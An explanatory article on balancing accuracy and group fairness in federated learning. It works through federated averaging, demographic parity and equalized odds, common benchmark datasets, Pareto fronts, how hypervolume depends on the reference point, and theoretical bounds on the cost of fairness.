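# Multi-objective fairness in federated learning: Pareto fronts, hypervolume, and the trade-off between accuracy and group fairness

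## Federated learning and the measures of group fairness

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with the organisations or devices that hold them. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends only the updated model to a central server, which combines it with the others. This is useful to hospitals and banks, because data protection law restricts how they share records. The resulting model can be accurate overall but still approve fewer loans for women than for men, or miss more diagnoses in one ethnic group than in another. Reducing such a difference often lowers accuracy, by an amount that varies from client to client. Multi-objective fairness treats accuracy and equal treatment as separate goals and looks for a range of models, each with a different balance between them.

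Three banks that want to predict which loan applicants will repay might hold the same kinds of information (income, age, past defaults) about different customers. Rafi, Noor and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Privacy-Preserving in Federated Learning*, call this horizontal federated learning, and most federated systems have this form. In vertical federated learning, organisations hold different information about the same people, so they cannot easily share one model design.

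### One round of federated averaging

Rafi and colleagues divide a training round into four phases: the server selects clients, sends them the current model, waits while they train it, and aggregates what comes back. Federated averaging, or FedAvg, was the first algorithm of this kind. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, set out its arithmetic. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bank *k* starts from the server's θ and moves it in the direction that lowers its own loss Fₖ, a measure of how wrong the predictions are on its own records:

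θₖ = θ − η∇Fₖ(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The server then takes a weighted average over the banks,

θ(new) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) θₖ

where nₖ is the number of records at bank *k* and n is the total.

Suppose the banks have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, and one parameter is 0.50 when the round begins. After local training it is 0.60 at the largest bank, 0.40 at the middle one and 0.10 at the smallest. The server weights these values by each bank's share of the records and gets 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.49. Local training moved the parameter four times as far at the smallest bank as at either of the others, but the shared value fell by only 0.01.

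Over many rounds, the procedure aims to minimise Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(θ), the average loss over all 10,000 records. The formula has no term for sex, race or age. Salazar and colleagues warn that weighting clients by size can worsen bias if the clients with the most data do not reflect the wider population.

Keeping records in place does not guarantee their privacy. Rafi and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct training samples from the gradients clients share. A fairness method that also requires clients to share statistics about demographic groups gives an attacker slightly more information.

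### Institutions, devices and personalised models

Federated learning is called cross-silo when the clients are a few institutions, such as three banks, and cross-device when they are thousands of phones. A bank holds many records and can usually join every round. Phones drop out, run low on power and differ in speed, so the server uses only a subset in each round. Salazar and colleagues give the example of a mobile keyboard whose predictions will suit owners of expensive handsets if the server keeps selecting those handsets. Research on accuracy and group fairness tends to focus on the cross-silo setting. Ye and Tang (2025), in *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, use two or three clients in their main experiments, which they describe as common in cross-silo work, and go up to 300 only on artificial data.

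FedAvg gives all three banks the same model, while a personalised method lets each bank keep part of the model to itself. In *PraFFL* (Ye, Kou and Tang, 2024), a shared part turns the applicant's details into an intermediate set of numbers, and a client-specific part turns those numbers into a prediction. The server averages only the shared parts and weights participating clients equally rather than by size. Personalisation helps when one model cannot suit every bank, but two applicants with identical records may then get different answers from two banks. This would conflict with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions whichever client holds their data.

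Models are personalised because clients' data differ, which is called heterogeneity. One bank may serve mostly older customers, another may see few women among its applicants, and a third may have twice the default rate of the others. These differences affect fairness because group shares and outcome rates both influence how far a shared model's decisions diverge between groups. Experimenters can control the degree of heterogeneity by dividing a dataset among artificial clients using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random ways of splitting a whole into parts. Ye and colleagues do this for the sensitive attribute, the feature (such as sex) that defines the groups. A smaller Dirichlet parameter produces larger differences, so clients look much alike at 100 and are very uneven at 0.1.

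### Client fairness and group fairness

The word "fairness" has two common meanings in this literature. Client fairness means that the model performs about equally well for every client. Salazar and colleagues give the example of a loan model that lacks it because the model works well for large banks and poorly for small ones. Group fairness means that the model treats demographic groups equally, whichever bank their members use.

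Methods for client fairness are typically based on clients' losses. *FairGFL* (2025), a paper on federated learning with graph data, cites two well-known examples: q-FedAvg, which increases the influence of clients with high losses, and Ditto, which balances each client's local performance against the usefulness of the global model. Neither requires data on anyone's sex or race. *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (Zeng, Chen and Lee, 2021) measures client fairness as the largest difference in loss between any two clients, and group fairness by comparing how often each group receives the positive decision.

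Client fairness and group fairness are similar when every client holds a single demographic group. Zeng and colleagues tested methods for client fairness in this setting by splitting each dataset by its sensitive attribute. Even then the goals differ, since equal losses do not imply equal approval rates. In practice, clients such as banks and hospitals serve mixed populations.

Group fairness is a small part of research on fairness in federated learning. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, divide the field into two families. Performance-oriented approaches try to equalise how well the model predicts, through the training objective, the averaging step, personalisation or evaluation. Capability-oriented approaches deal with unequal computing power, data and connectivity by selecting participants, allocating resources and designing incentives.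 They list seven notions of fairness, several of which concern rewards and waiting times for clients. Of the 14 methods they compare, only three deal with disparities between demographic groups, and one of those is an attack designed to make a model less fair. They also define group fairness as equity among demographic groups "of clients", which blurs the distinction between clients and the people whose data they hold. When the client is a hospital, for example, sex and race are attributes of its patients. Salazar and colleagues, whose updated survey runs to March 2025, found 48 works specifically on group fairness, the earliest from 2020.

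### The measures, from one table

Suppose the banks test their shared model on 200 past borrowers, 100 men and 100 women, and compare its decisions with whether each borrower repaid. Approval is the positive prediction, and repayment is the positive outcome.

| Outcome and decision | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 8 | 12 | 20 |
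| Defaulted, model approves | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 12 | 36 | 48 |

**Error rate** is the share of wrong decisions: (20 + 12) / 200, or 16%. Accuracy is the remaining 84%.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of two success rates, one for each true outcome. The model approves 120 of the 140 people who repaid (85.7%) and refuses 48 of the 60 who defaulted (80%), so its balanced accuracy is 82.9%. A model can't get a high balanced accuracy by always predicting the more common outcome. If it approved everyone, its accuracy on these borrowers would be 70%, because 70% of them repaid, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

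The **demographic parity gap** is the absolute difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. If a lending model approves 80 of 100 men and 52 of 100 women, the gap is 28 percentage points. The measure does not depend on whether applicants later repaid their loans. Critics object that it leaves out individual merit, while defenders value it where past decisions may have been biased.

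**Equal opportunity** compares the rate of positive decisions between groups, counting only the people who deserved one. Among those who repaid, the model approves 72 of 80 men (90%) and 48 of 60 women (80%), a gap of 10 percentage points.

**Equalized odds** adds the same comparison for people with the negative outcome. Among those who defaulted, the model approves 8 of 20 men (40%) and 4 of 40 women (10%), a gap of 30 points. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds the two gaps to get a single number, which is 40 points here. Another common choice is to take the larger gap, which is 30 points.

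A model can satisfy some of these measures and fail others. The model makes 16 errors among the men and 16 among the women, so it is equally accurate for both groups. If it also errs on 16% of borrowers at each bank, it satisfies client fairness as well. Yet it approves men far more often than women. Each gap can also differ depending on whether it is computed inside one bank or on the pooled records of all three.

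Comparing published figures without checking the formula can also mislead by up to a factor of two, because papers define the measure differently. Zeng and colleagues use the gap between two groups, as above, in their theoretical analysis. In their experiments, they report the largest distance between any group's positive rate and the overall rate, and Ye and colleagues also use this second definition. The overall approval rate in the table is 66%, which is 14 points from each group's rate, so the same model would score 14 instead of 28. With two groups of unequal size, the second measure is between half the first and the whole of it.

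### Four datasets

Much of the evidence on these trade-offs comes from four datasets, three real and one artificial. In each, the share of positive labels determines the error rate of a model that gives everyone the more common answer. The shares below are calculated from the class ratios that Le Quy and colleagues report. They can vary slightly depending on how a study removes incomplete records.

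ADULT comes from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, according to *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021). The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset has 48,842 records, or 45,222 after cleaning, and 24.8% of the labels are positive. Researchers mostly use gender as the sensitive attribute, according to *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods.

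The COMPAS dataset covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and is named after the software that scored their risk of reoffending. The task is to predict whether a defendant reoffends within two years, with race and sex as sensitive attributes. Of the dataset's 7,214 records, 6,172 remain after cleaning. If reoffending counts as the positive outcome, 45.5% of the labels are positive. *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) treats "no recidivism" as the favourable label, which makes 54.5% of them positive.

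BANK contains data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, and the task is to predict whether a customer will subscribe to a term deposit. Age is the sensitive attribute. Of the 45,211 records, 11.7% are positive, a positive-to-negative ratio of 1 to 7.55. A model that predicts "no" for every customer is therefore right about 88% of the time. Some studies use a smaller version. *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off*, for example, uses 30,488 records and divides customers at age 25.

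SYNTHETIC is an artificial dataset from Zeng and colleagues, who adapted an earlier generator to make the data more unbalanced. The version Ye and Tang use has 5,000 samples, each with two ordinary features and one binary sensitive feature. The generator's settings determine the share of positive labels, so it doesn't reflect any real population.

Researchers simulate federated learning on all four datasets by splitting each one into pieces and treating the pieces as clients. Zeng and colleagues divide ADULT between two clients, split COMPAS between two by age, and split BANK among three by loan decision. The heterogeneity in these experiments therefore depends partly on how the experimenters chose to split the data, and three real banks could differ from one another in other ways.

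## Pareto fronts and how hypervolume scores them

Suppose the three banks train several versions of their loan model and measure the error rate and demographic parity gap of each. Model A makes the wrong decision for 10% of applicants and approves men 40 percentage points more often than women, so it scores (0.10, 0.40). Model B scores (0.20, 0.15) and model C scores (0.35, 0.05). Lower is better for both numbers. A makes the fewest errors, C has the smallest gap, and B is a compromise. The banks need to know which models are worth considering, and a researcher comparing two training methods needs to know which one produced the better set of models.

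### Dominance and Pareto optimality

Write each model as a pair p = (p₁, p₂), where p₁ is its error rate and p₂ its demographic parity gap. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define three relations between two models p and q:

- p weakly dominates q if p₁ ≤ q₁ and p₂ ≤ q₂.
- p dominates q if it weakly dominates q and is better on at least one of the two numbers.
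- p strongly dominates q if it is better on both: p₁ < q₁ and p₂ < q₂.

Model B strongly dominates a model at (0.25, 0.20), so the banks would have no reason to use that model. None of A, B and C dominates another.

A model is Pareto optimal if no achievable model dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of score pairs of all Pareto-optimal models. From a point on the front, the banks can't reduce either the errors or the gap without increasing the other.

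Weak Pareto optimality is a lower standard that requires only that no achievable model strongly dominates the model in question. When fairness is measured by the demographic parity gap, some very poor models meet this standard. A constant predictor, which gives everyone the same answer, always has a gap of zero. On the 200 past borrowers in the earlier table, its error rate is 30% if it approves everyone and 70% if it refuses everyone, so approving everyone dominates refusing everyone. But no model can have a gap below zero, so no model beats refusing everyone on both error rate and gap, and refusing everyone is weakly Pareto optimal. A proof that a training method reaches weakly Pareto-optimal models therefore doesn't rule out a useless one.

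### The true front and the models a method finds

The true front depends on every model the chosen design could produce, but training produces only a few of them. Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018) note in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* that a front can contain infinitely many trade-offs when the objectives vary continuously. Researchers therefore approximate the front. In *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, Tang, Liang and Li (2026) judge an approximation by its convergence, meaning how close its solutions are to the true front, and its diversity, meaning how well they spread along it.

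Many papers also use "Pareto front" for the approximation. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) defines the front of a set of observations as the observations that no other observation in the set dominates. By this definition, A, B and C form a front. They could still be far from the true front, because a better method might find a model at (0.09, 0.12), which dominates both A and B.

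The front a method finds also varies with the random seed used in training. A plot from a single run doesn't show this variation, so Watanabe's software combines several runs. It can draw, for example, the boundary of the outcomes that at least half of the runs match or beat.

Dominance can also be used to compare sets of models. Set P is better than set Q if every model in Q is weakly dominated by some model in P, and the reverse is not true. *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) points out that this test rarely picks a winner in practice, because rival methods typically produce sets that don't dominate each other. If one method found A and C and another found only B, neither set would be better by this test. Hypervolume gives each set a single number, so any two sets can be ranked.

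### Computing the hypervolume

The calculation starts from a reference point r = (r₁, r₂), a fixed bad outcome. Each model p covers a rectangle with p at one corner and r at the opposite one. The rectangle contains every outcome that p matches or beats and that is no worse than r. The hypervolume of a set S is the area that its rectangles cover together, counting any overlap once:

H(S) = area of ⋃ₚ [p₁, r₁] × [p₂, r₂], over all p in S with p₁ ≤ r₁ and p₂ ≤ r₂

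With three objectives, the hypervolume is a volume, and the same definition works for any number of objectives. Computing it exactly becomes very slow with many objectives, but with two it takes little more than sorting the models.

Neither the error rate nor the demographic parity gap can exceed 1, so (1, 1) is the worst conceivable outcome and a natural reference point. To find the area for the banks' three models, cut it into vertical strips at each model's error rate:

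- Between error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, only A's rectangle is present. The strip's area is 0.10 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.060.
- Between 0.20 and 0.35, B's rectangle reaches furthest, and the area is 0.15 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.1275.
- Between 0.35 and 1, C's rectangle reaches furthest, and the area is 0.65 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.6175.

The total is 0.805, so the set matches or beats 80.5% of all possible outcomes. If the reference point is instead (1.1, 1.1), the total is 1.000, and if it is (0.5, 0.5), the total is 0.130.

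Some papers report a normalised hypervolume, which also uses an ideal point. *HEMO* (2026) does this because the combinatorial problems it studies have very different scales. If the ideal point is (0, 0), the banks can divide each total by the area that a perfect model would cover. The results are 80.5% for the reference point (1, 1), 82.6% for (1.1, 1.1) and 52% for (0.5, 0.5). Normalising puts the scores on a common scale, but they still depend on the reference point.

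### What each model contributes

The hypervolume contribution of a model is the area that the set would lose without it:

H(p, S) = H(S) − H(S without p)

Without B, the area between error rates of 0.20 and 0.35 would reach down only to A's gap of 0.40 instead of B's 0.15, so B contributes (0.35 − 0.20) × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.0375. With (1, 1) as the reference point, A contributes (0.20 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.40) = 0.060 and C contributes (1 − 0.35) × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.065.

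| Reference point | Hypervolume of the set | A contributes | B contributes | C contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 1.000 | 0.070 | 0.0375 | 0.075 |
| (1, 1) | 0.805 | 0.060 | 0.0375 | 0.065 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.130 | 0.010 | 0.0375 | 0.015 |
| (0.35, 0.40) | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0 |

The contributions usually add up to much less than the total, because most of the area lies in more than one rectangle.

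B's contribution is the same in every row because A's gap limits it on one side and C's error rate limits it on the other. A has no neighbour with a lower error rate and a larger gap, so the area that only A covers extends to the reference point's gap, r₂. Similarly, the area that only C covers extends to the reference point's error rate, r₁. Moving the reference point outwards therefore increases the contributions of A and C but not that of B. With three or more objectives, the contributions of other solutions along the edges of the front can also depend on the reference point.

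The choice of reference point affects which model looks most valuable. With (1, 1), C contributes most and B least, while with (0.5, 0.5), B contributes most and A least. Some algorithms use contributions to guide training or decide which solutions to keep. SMS-EMOA, which Tang and colleagues test, repeatedly discards the solution with the smallest contribution. Applied to the banks' models, that rule would drop B, the compromise model, with (1, 1) and A, the most accurate model, with (0.5, 0.5).

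A dominated model contributes nothing, but it can distort the contributions of other models. If the banks add a model at (0.25, 0.20), the total area stays the same because B already covers it. But B's contribution falls from 0.0375 to 0.0175, because the new model would cover part of B's area if B were removed. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that this happens when only one model in the set dominates the added model. The simplest solution is to discard dominated models before comparing contributions.

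### Why hypervolume is popular

If set P is better than set Q under Pareto dominance, P has the larger hypervolume, provided that the reference point is suitable. Researchers call this strict Pareto compliance. Kager and Thielen (2026), in *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation*, describe hypervolume as the only commonly used measure of a single set known to have this property. The reference point matters because a model outside its limits scores zero. With a reference point of (0.5, 0.5), for example, models at (0.60, 0.10) and (0.70, 0.20) both score zero, although the first dominates the second.

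Other measures can get such comparisons wrong. Generational distance, for example, is the average distance from a method's solutions to the nearest points on a reference front. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering* (2020) gives an example with a reference front of (1, 0) and (0, 10). A solution at (2, 5) dominates one at (3, 9), but its distance to the front is about 5.1, against 3.2 for the dominated solution. Generational distance therefore ranks the worse solution higher. With a reference point of (10, 10), the hypervolume is 40 for the better solution and 7 for the worse one.

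Generational distance also requires a reference front, which is a problem when the true one is unknown. Hypervolume needs only the models' scores and a reference point. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) notes that the true front has the largest possible hypervolume if all its points dominate the reference point. A higher score can therefore be a sign of progress towards the true front even when that front is unknown, but it does not show how far away the front is. If the banks' models scored 0.805, for example, the true maximum could be 0.81 or 0.95.

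Changing the units of an objective does not affect the ranking of sets, as long as the reference point changes with them. This condition is easy to overlook with demographic parity, because the alternative measure described earlier halves the gap when two groups are equal in size. If the reference point stayed at (1, 1), switching to that measure would raise the score of the banks' models from 0.805 to 0.8525, even though the models would be no better.

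### What a single number hides

Model A on its own has a hypervolume of 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 with the reference point (1, 1). A model at (0.40, 0.10) has the same score. Model A is accurate but approves men far more often than women, while the second model treats the groups more equally but is wrong about two applicants in five. Hypervolume alone doesn't show which objective a method failed on, so readers also need the error rates and gaps.

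One objective can also dominate the score if the models differ much more on it than on the other. Watanabe gives an extreme example in which one objective varies by only 0.00001 and the other by 1. More realistically, the banks' models might have error rates between 0.15 and 0.16 and gaps between 0 and 0.30. For a model with the worst of both, (0.16, 0.30), and the reference point (1, 1), cutting the error rate to 0.15 raises the hypervolume by about 1%, while cutting the gap to zero raises it by 43%. A method could therefore win the comparison by reducing the gap while barely improving accuracy. Watanabe recommends a reference point close to the observed scores, which gives small differences more weight.

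Hypervolume also scores some Pareto-optimal trade-offs higher than others. It gives high scores to knee points, where the front bends sharply and a small further gain on one objective causes a large loss on the other. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering* compares two knee points, (2, 6) and (9, 2), with three well-spread points on the same front, (1, 10), (7, 5) and (12, 1.5). With the reference point (13, 11), the two knee points together score 71 and the other three score 45.5. This scoring suits someone who wants a compromise, but a bank that must keep its fairness gap below a legal limit might prefer a point elsewhere on the front.

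The same source recommends removing trivial solutions before the evaluation because they can have a large effect on it. For group fairness, the constant predictor is an obvious candidate for removal. If its error rate were 0.45, it alone would have a hypervolume of 0.55 with the reference point (1, 1), slightly more than model A.

A method that outputs 1,000 models also has an advantage over one that outputs five, because adding any non-dominated model inside the reference point's limits increases the area. Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang (2022), in *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, recommend selecting the same number of solutions from each method before comparing them. In one of their tests, 100 well-chosen solutions scored almost as high as the full set of 5,985, so matching the numbers matters most when one of the sets is small.

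### How the reference point can reverse a ranking

Li and Yao give an example in which changing the reference point changes which of two fixed solution sets, P and Q, has the larger hypervolume. With the reference point (11, 9), P has a hypervolume of 44 and Q has 40. With (10, 11), P has 48 and Q has 49.

*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering* gives a similar example. One set contains only the two ends of a straight front, (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other contains four points between them: (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). With the reference point (6, 6), the two ends score 11 and the four inner points score 19. With (11, 11), the ends score 96 and the inner points 94, because the more distant reference point adds long strips of area that only the ends cover.

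The banks' models can produce a reversal as well. Suppose one method finds A and C, and another finds only B. With the reference point at (1, 1), A and C together score 0.7675 and B scores 0.68. With it at (0.5, 0.5), B scores higher, 0.105 to 0.0925. Whether the extremes (A and C) or the compromise (B) should rank higher depends on what the banks want, but the choice of reference point decides the ranking even if nobody states a preference. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes the general pattern that a distant reference point favours extreme solutions and a near one gives more weight to those in between.

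### How researchers choose the point

Most choices of reference point start from the nadir point, which combines the worst value of each objective found on the front. For the banks' models it is (0.35, 0.40), the last row of the table above, where A and C contribute nothing. To give the end points some weight, researchers usually move the reference point slightly further out. Kager and Thielen mention 1.1 times the nadir point as typical. Another version adds 10% of the front's range to the nadir point on each objective, which gives (0.375, 0.435) here. Even then, B contributes more than ten times as much as either A or C.

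The distance beyond the nadir point varies widely between studies. Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues, in *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, found settings from 0% to 100% beyond it in papers that used the same test problem. They propose a rule based on the number of solutions, μ. For two objectives, with the front rescaled to run from 0 to 1 on each, the reference point is (r, r), where

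r = 1 + 1/(μ − 1)

If the solutions are evenly spaced along a straight front, this rule gives them all the same contribution. It yields 1.1 for 11 solutions, in line with the common 10% margin, but 1.5 for three. The banks would then use the reference point (0.475, 0.575), and A, B and C would contribute 0.0175, 0.0375 and 0.0125. B still contributes the most because the front bends there.

When the true front is unknown, researchers often estimate the nadir point from the non-dominated solutions of all the methods they compare. Tang and colleagues found that this fails when some methods are much worse than others, because the weak methods fall outside the limits set by the nadir point and all score zero. They instead generated random solutions, took the worst values among the non-dominated ones, and added a 10% margin.

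Machine-learning papers often use simpler reference points. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) mostly uses an accuracy of zero on every task, or an error rate of 1. *APEX* (2026), a study of image generation, uses the original model's scores in its main results, so the hypervolume measures improvement over that model. Elsewhere it uses scores from early in training, so its hypervolumes are not all comparable.

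Whatever the choice, a comparison is meaningful only if it treats every method alike. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), which covers problems where several decision-makers each have their own objectives, recommends constructing the reference point the same way for all sets and basing it on a justified estimate of the attainable scores. It also repeats its evaluation with the reference point at different distances, which would expose reversals like the ones above.

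## Why accuracy and group fairness conflict, and when they do not

Of the 200 past borrowers in the earlier table, 80 of the 100 men and 60 of the 100 women repaid. A model that predicted perfectly would approve exactly those people, so its demographic parity gap would be 20 percentage points. To close the gap, the banks would have to make errors by refusing men who would repay, approving women who would default, or both. The same model would have no equal opportunity gap, because it would approve everyone in both groups who would repay. Whether fairness reduces accuracy therefore depends on the measure of fairness. It also depends on how well the data predict outcomes in each group.

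### The error bound for demographic parity

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower bound on the errors of any model with a small demographic parity gap. For group 0, let p₀ be the share of people with the positive label, q₀ the share who receive a positive prediction, and E₀ the error rate. The same quantities for group 1 are p₁, q₁ and E₁. The demographic parity gap is d = |q₀ − q₁|.

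**Step 1.** Within a group, wrong approvals raise q above p and wrong refusals lower it, so q − p is the share of wrong approvals minus the share of wrong refusals. The error rate is the sum of the same two shares. A difference between two shares can't exceed their sum, so

|p₀ − q₀| ≤ E₀ and |p₁ − q₁| ≤ E₁

Among the women in the table, the model wrongly approves 4 and wrongly refuses 12, so their error rate is 16% and their approval rate is 8 points below their repayment rate. Among the men, it wrongly approves 8 and wrongly refuses 8, so their error rate is also 16%, but their approval rate equals their repayment rate.

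**Step 2.** The direct distance from p₀ to p₁ is no longer than the route through q₀ and q₁:

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − p₁|

**Step 3.** Replacing the first and last terms with the error rates from step 1, and the middle term with d, gives |p₀ − p₁| ≤ E₀ + d + E₁, or

E₀ + E₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − d

The proof holds for any algorithm and any amount of data, whether or not the model uses the sensitive attribute. If the banks required a gap of zero, the error rates for men and women would add up to at least 0.20, so at least one group would have an error rate of at least 0.10. The model in the table has a gap of 0.28, which is larger than the difference in repayment rates, so the bound does not limit its errors.

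Some models reach the bound exactly. For example, a model that predicted repayment perfectly could approve all 60 women who would repay but only 60 of the 80 men who would. Its gap would be zero, and its error rates would be 0.20 for men and 0 for women.

### The bound on ADULT

Zhao and Gordon report that 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women in the ADULT dataset earn more than $50,000, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. If a classifier predicts this income level at the same rate for both groups, its error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19.7%.

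The limit on overall accuracy is looser because the groups differ in size. A model with a gap of zero makes the fewest errors when they are all in the smaller group, which here means wrongly predicting a high income for 19.7% of the women. Women are 32.7% of the records, so the overall error rate on ADULT is at least 6.4%, and accuracy is at most 93.6%. A low overall error rate can also hide a high one in a small group, which is why Zhao and Gordon add the group error rates without weighting them by size.

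They tested the trade-off with adversarial training. One network predicts income, and a second predicts the person's gender from the first network's internal features. The first network is trained both to predict income accurately and to produce features that make gender hard to predict, with a weight that sets the importance of the second goal. The last column below is the bound calculated from each measured gap.

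| Weight on hiding gender | Overall error rate | Sum of group error rates | Demographic parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

With an adversary weight of 5, the gap is 15.7 points smaller than with no adversary, and the overall error rate is only 0.9 points higher. Over the same range, the lower bound on the sum rises by 0.157, while the measured sum rises by only 0.020. The measured sum can rise less than the bound because it is already far above the bound with no adversary.

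### Total error and additional error

The bound limits a model's total error. The banks would also want to know how many additional errors a fairness requirement causes. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, measure this as the difference between the lowest error achievable with the requirement and without it. If the most accurate model already meets the requirement, the difference is zero. For stricter requirements, if models may randomise their decisions, each further equal reduction in the demographic parity gap raises the lowest achievable error by at least as much as the one before.

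The accuracy lost by closing a gap between groups depends on which decisions change. Let η be an applicant's probability of repaying, given everything the bank knows. The most accurate model approves the applicant if η is above 0.5. Reversing its decision raises the chance of an error by |2η − 1|. The chance rises from 45% to 55% for an applicant with η = 0.55, and from 5% to 95% for one with η = 0.95. Reversing the most uncertain decisions first therefore closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. If the model can use the sensitive attribute, this amounts to setting a separate approval threshold for each group. If it can't, the best rule adjusts each applicant's threshold according to how strongly their other details suggest which group they belong to.

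This explains how the ADULT gap could shrink with so little loss of accuracy. Many people in the data have incomes that are hard to predict, and changing those predictions adds few errors. For the same reason, a more accurate model can lose more accuracy in reaching demographic parity. A perfect model of ADULT would have a gap of 0.197, and closing it would add at least 0.197 to the sum of the error rates, about ten times the increase in the experiment.

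Even when the bound is zero, closing the gap can reduce accuracy. Suppose 30% of each group would repay a loan. The data predict perfectly who will repay in the first group, but every applicant in the second looks the same. The most accurate model approves 30% of the first group and nobody in the second, so approval rates differ by 30 points even though repayment rates are equal. Approving a random 30% of the second group would close the gap but raise that group's error rate from 30% to 42%.

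### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

The bound does not apply to measures that compare people with the same true outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds partly for this reason. They object that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever outcomes differ between groups, and that a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recommends another measure that a perfect predictor always satisfies, accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups.

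Real predictors are imperfect, and often more so for one group. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) give an example with exam scores in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* Half the candidates in each group are qualified, and their scores are normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Unqualified candidates' scores have the same standard deviation, but their mean is 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. The exam therefore separates qualified from unqualified candidates less well in the disadvantaged group. Dutta and colleagues approximate the error rates. The table gives the exact rates for their distributions, assuming groups of equal size.

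| Rule | Qualified candidates rejected (disadvantaged / advantaged) | Unqualified candidates accepted (disadvantaged / advantaged) | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate: pass marks of 2.5 and 2 | 6.7% / 2.3% | 6.7% / 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Equal opportunity: pass mark of 2 for both | 2.3% / 2.3% | 15.9% / 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Equal opportunity: pass mark of 2.5 for both | 6.7% / 6.7% | 6.7% / 0.6% | 5.2% |
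| Equalized odds | 6.7% / 6.7% | 6.7% / 6.7% | 6.7% |

An employer can equalise the rejection rates for qualified candidates by lowering the pass mark for the disadvantaged group, which lets in more unqualified candidates, or by raising it for the advantaged group, which turns away more qualified ones. Of the solutions that equalise these rates, a common pass mark of about 2.3 has the lowest overall error rate, 4.9%.

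Equalized odds reduces accuracy more because the rates of both kinds of error must match across groups. The employer can't use the exam to make predictions for the disadvantaged group as accurate as those for the advantaged group, so it has to make the advantaged group's predictions less accurate. Hardt and colleagues show how to do this with two thresholds. Candidates above the higher threshold always pass, those below the lower one always fail, and those in between pass or fail at random.

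The most accurate rule in this example accepts exactly half of each group, so it already satisfies demographic parity, but enforcing equal opportunity would lower its accuracy. For the loan model with perfect foresight, enforcing demographic parity lowers accuracy and enforcing equal opportunity does not, so neither measure always requires the smaller loss of accuracy.

Hardt and colleagues also estimated costs on real credit scores, using 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003 and four racial groups. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid a serious default. They report the cost in profit, as a share of the most the lender could earn with a separate threshold for each group and no fairness rule:

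| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

These losses don't measure lost accuracy, because a default costs this lender about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. The ranking is still informative. The scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and equalized odds prevented the lender from using that extra accuracy. Hardt and colleagues see it as an advantage that the lender bears the cost, because the lender can reduce it by collecting better information about the groups it predicts poorly.

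### When better data shrink the trade-off

Dutta and colleagues argue that the exam-score trade-off may be caused by a flaw in the exam. Suppose a better exam gave unqualified candidates in the disadvantaged group a mean score of 0, the same as in the other group. A pass mark of 2, which looks less accurate on the original scores, would then be both fair and the most accurate rule.

They prove that such "ideal" distributions always exist when the data separate outcomes less well in one group. But many different ideal distributions can fit the same data, and the proof doesn't show that any of them describes the real population. The banks therefore couldn't use it to dismiss a measured loss of accuracy.

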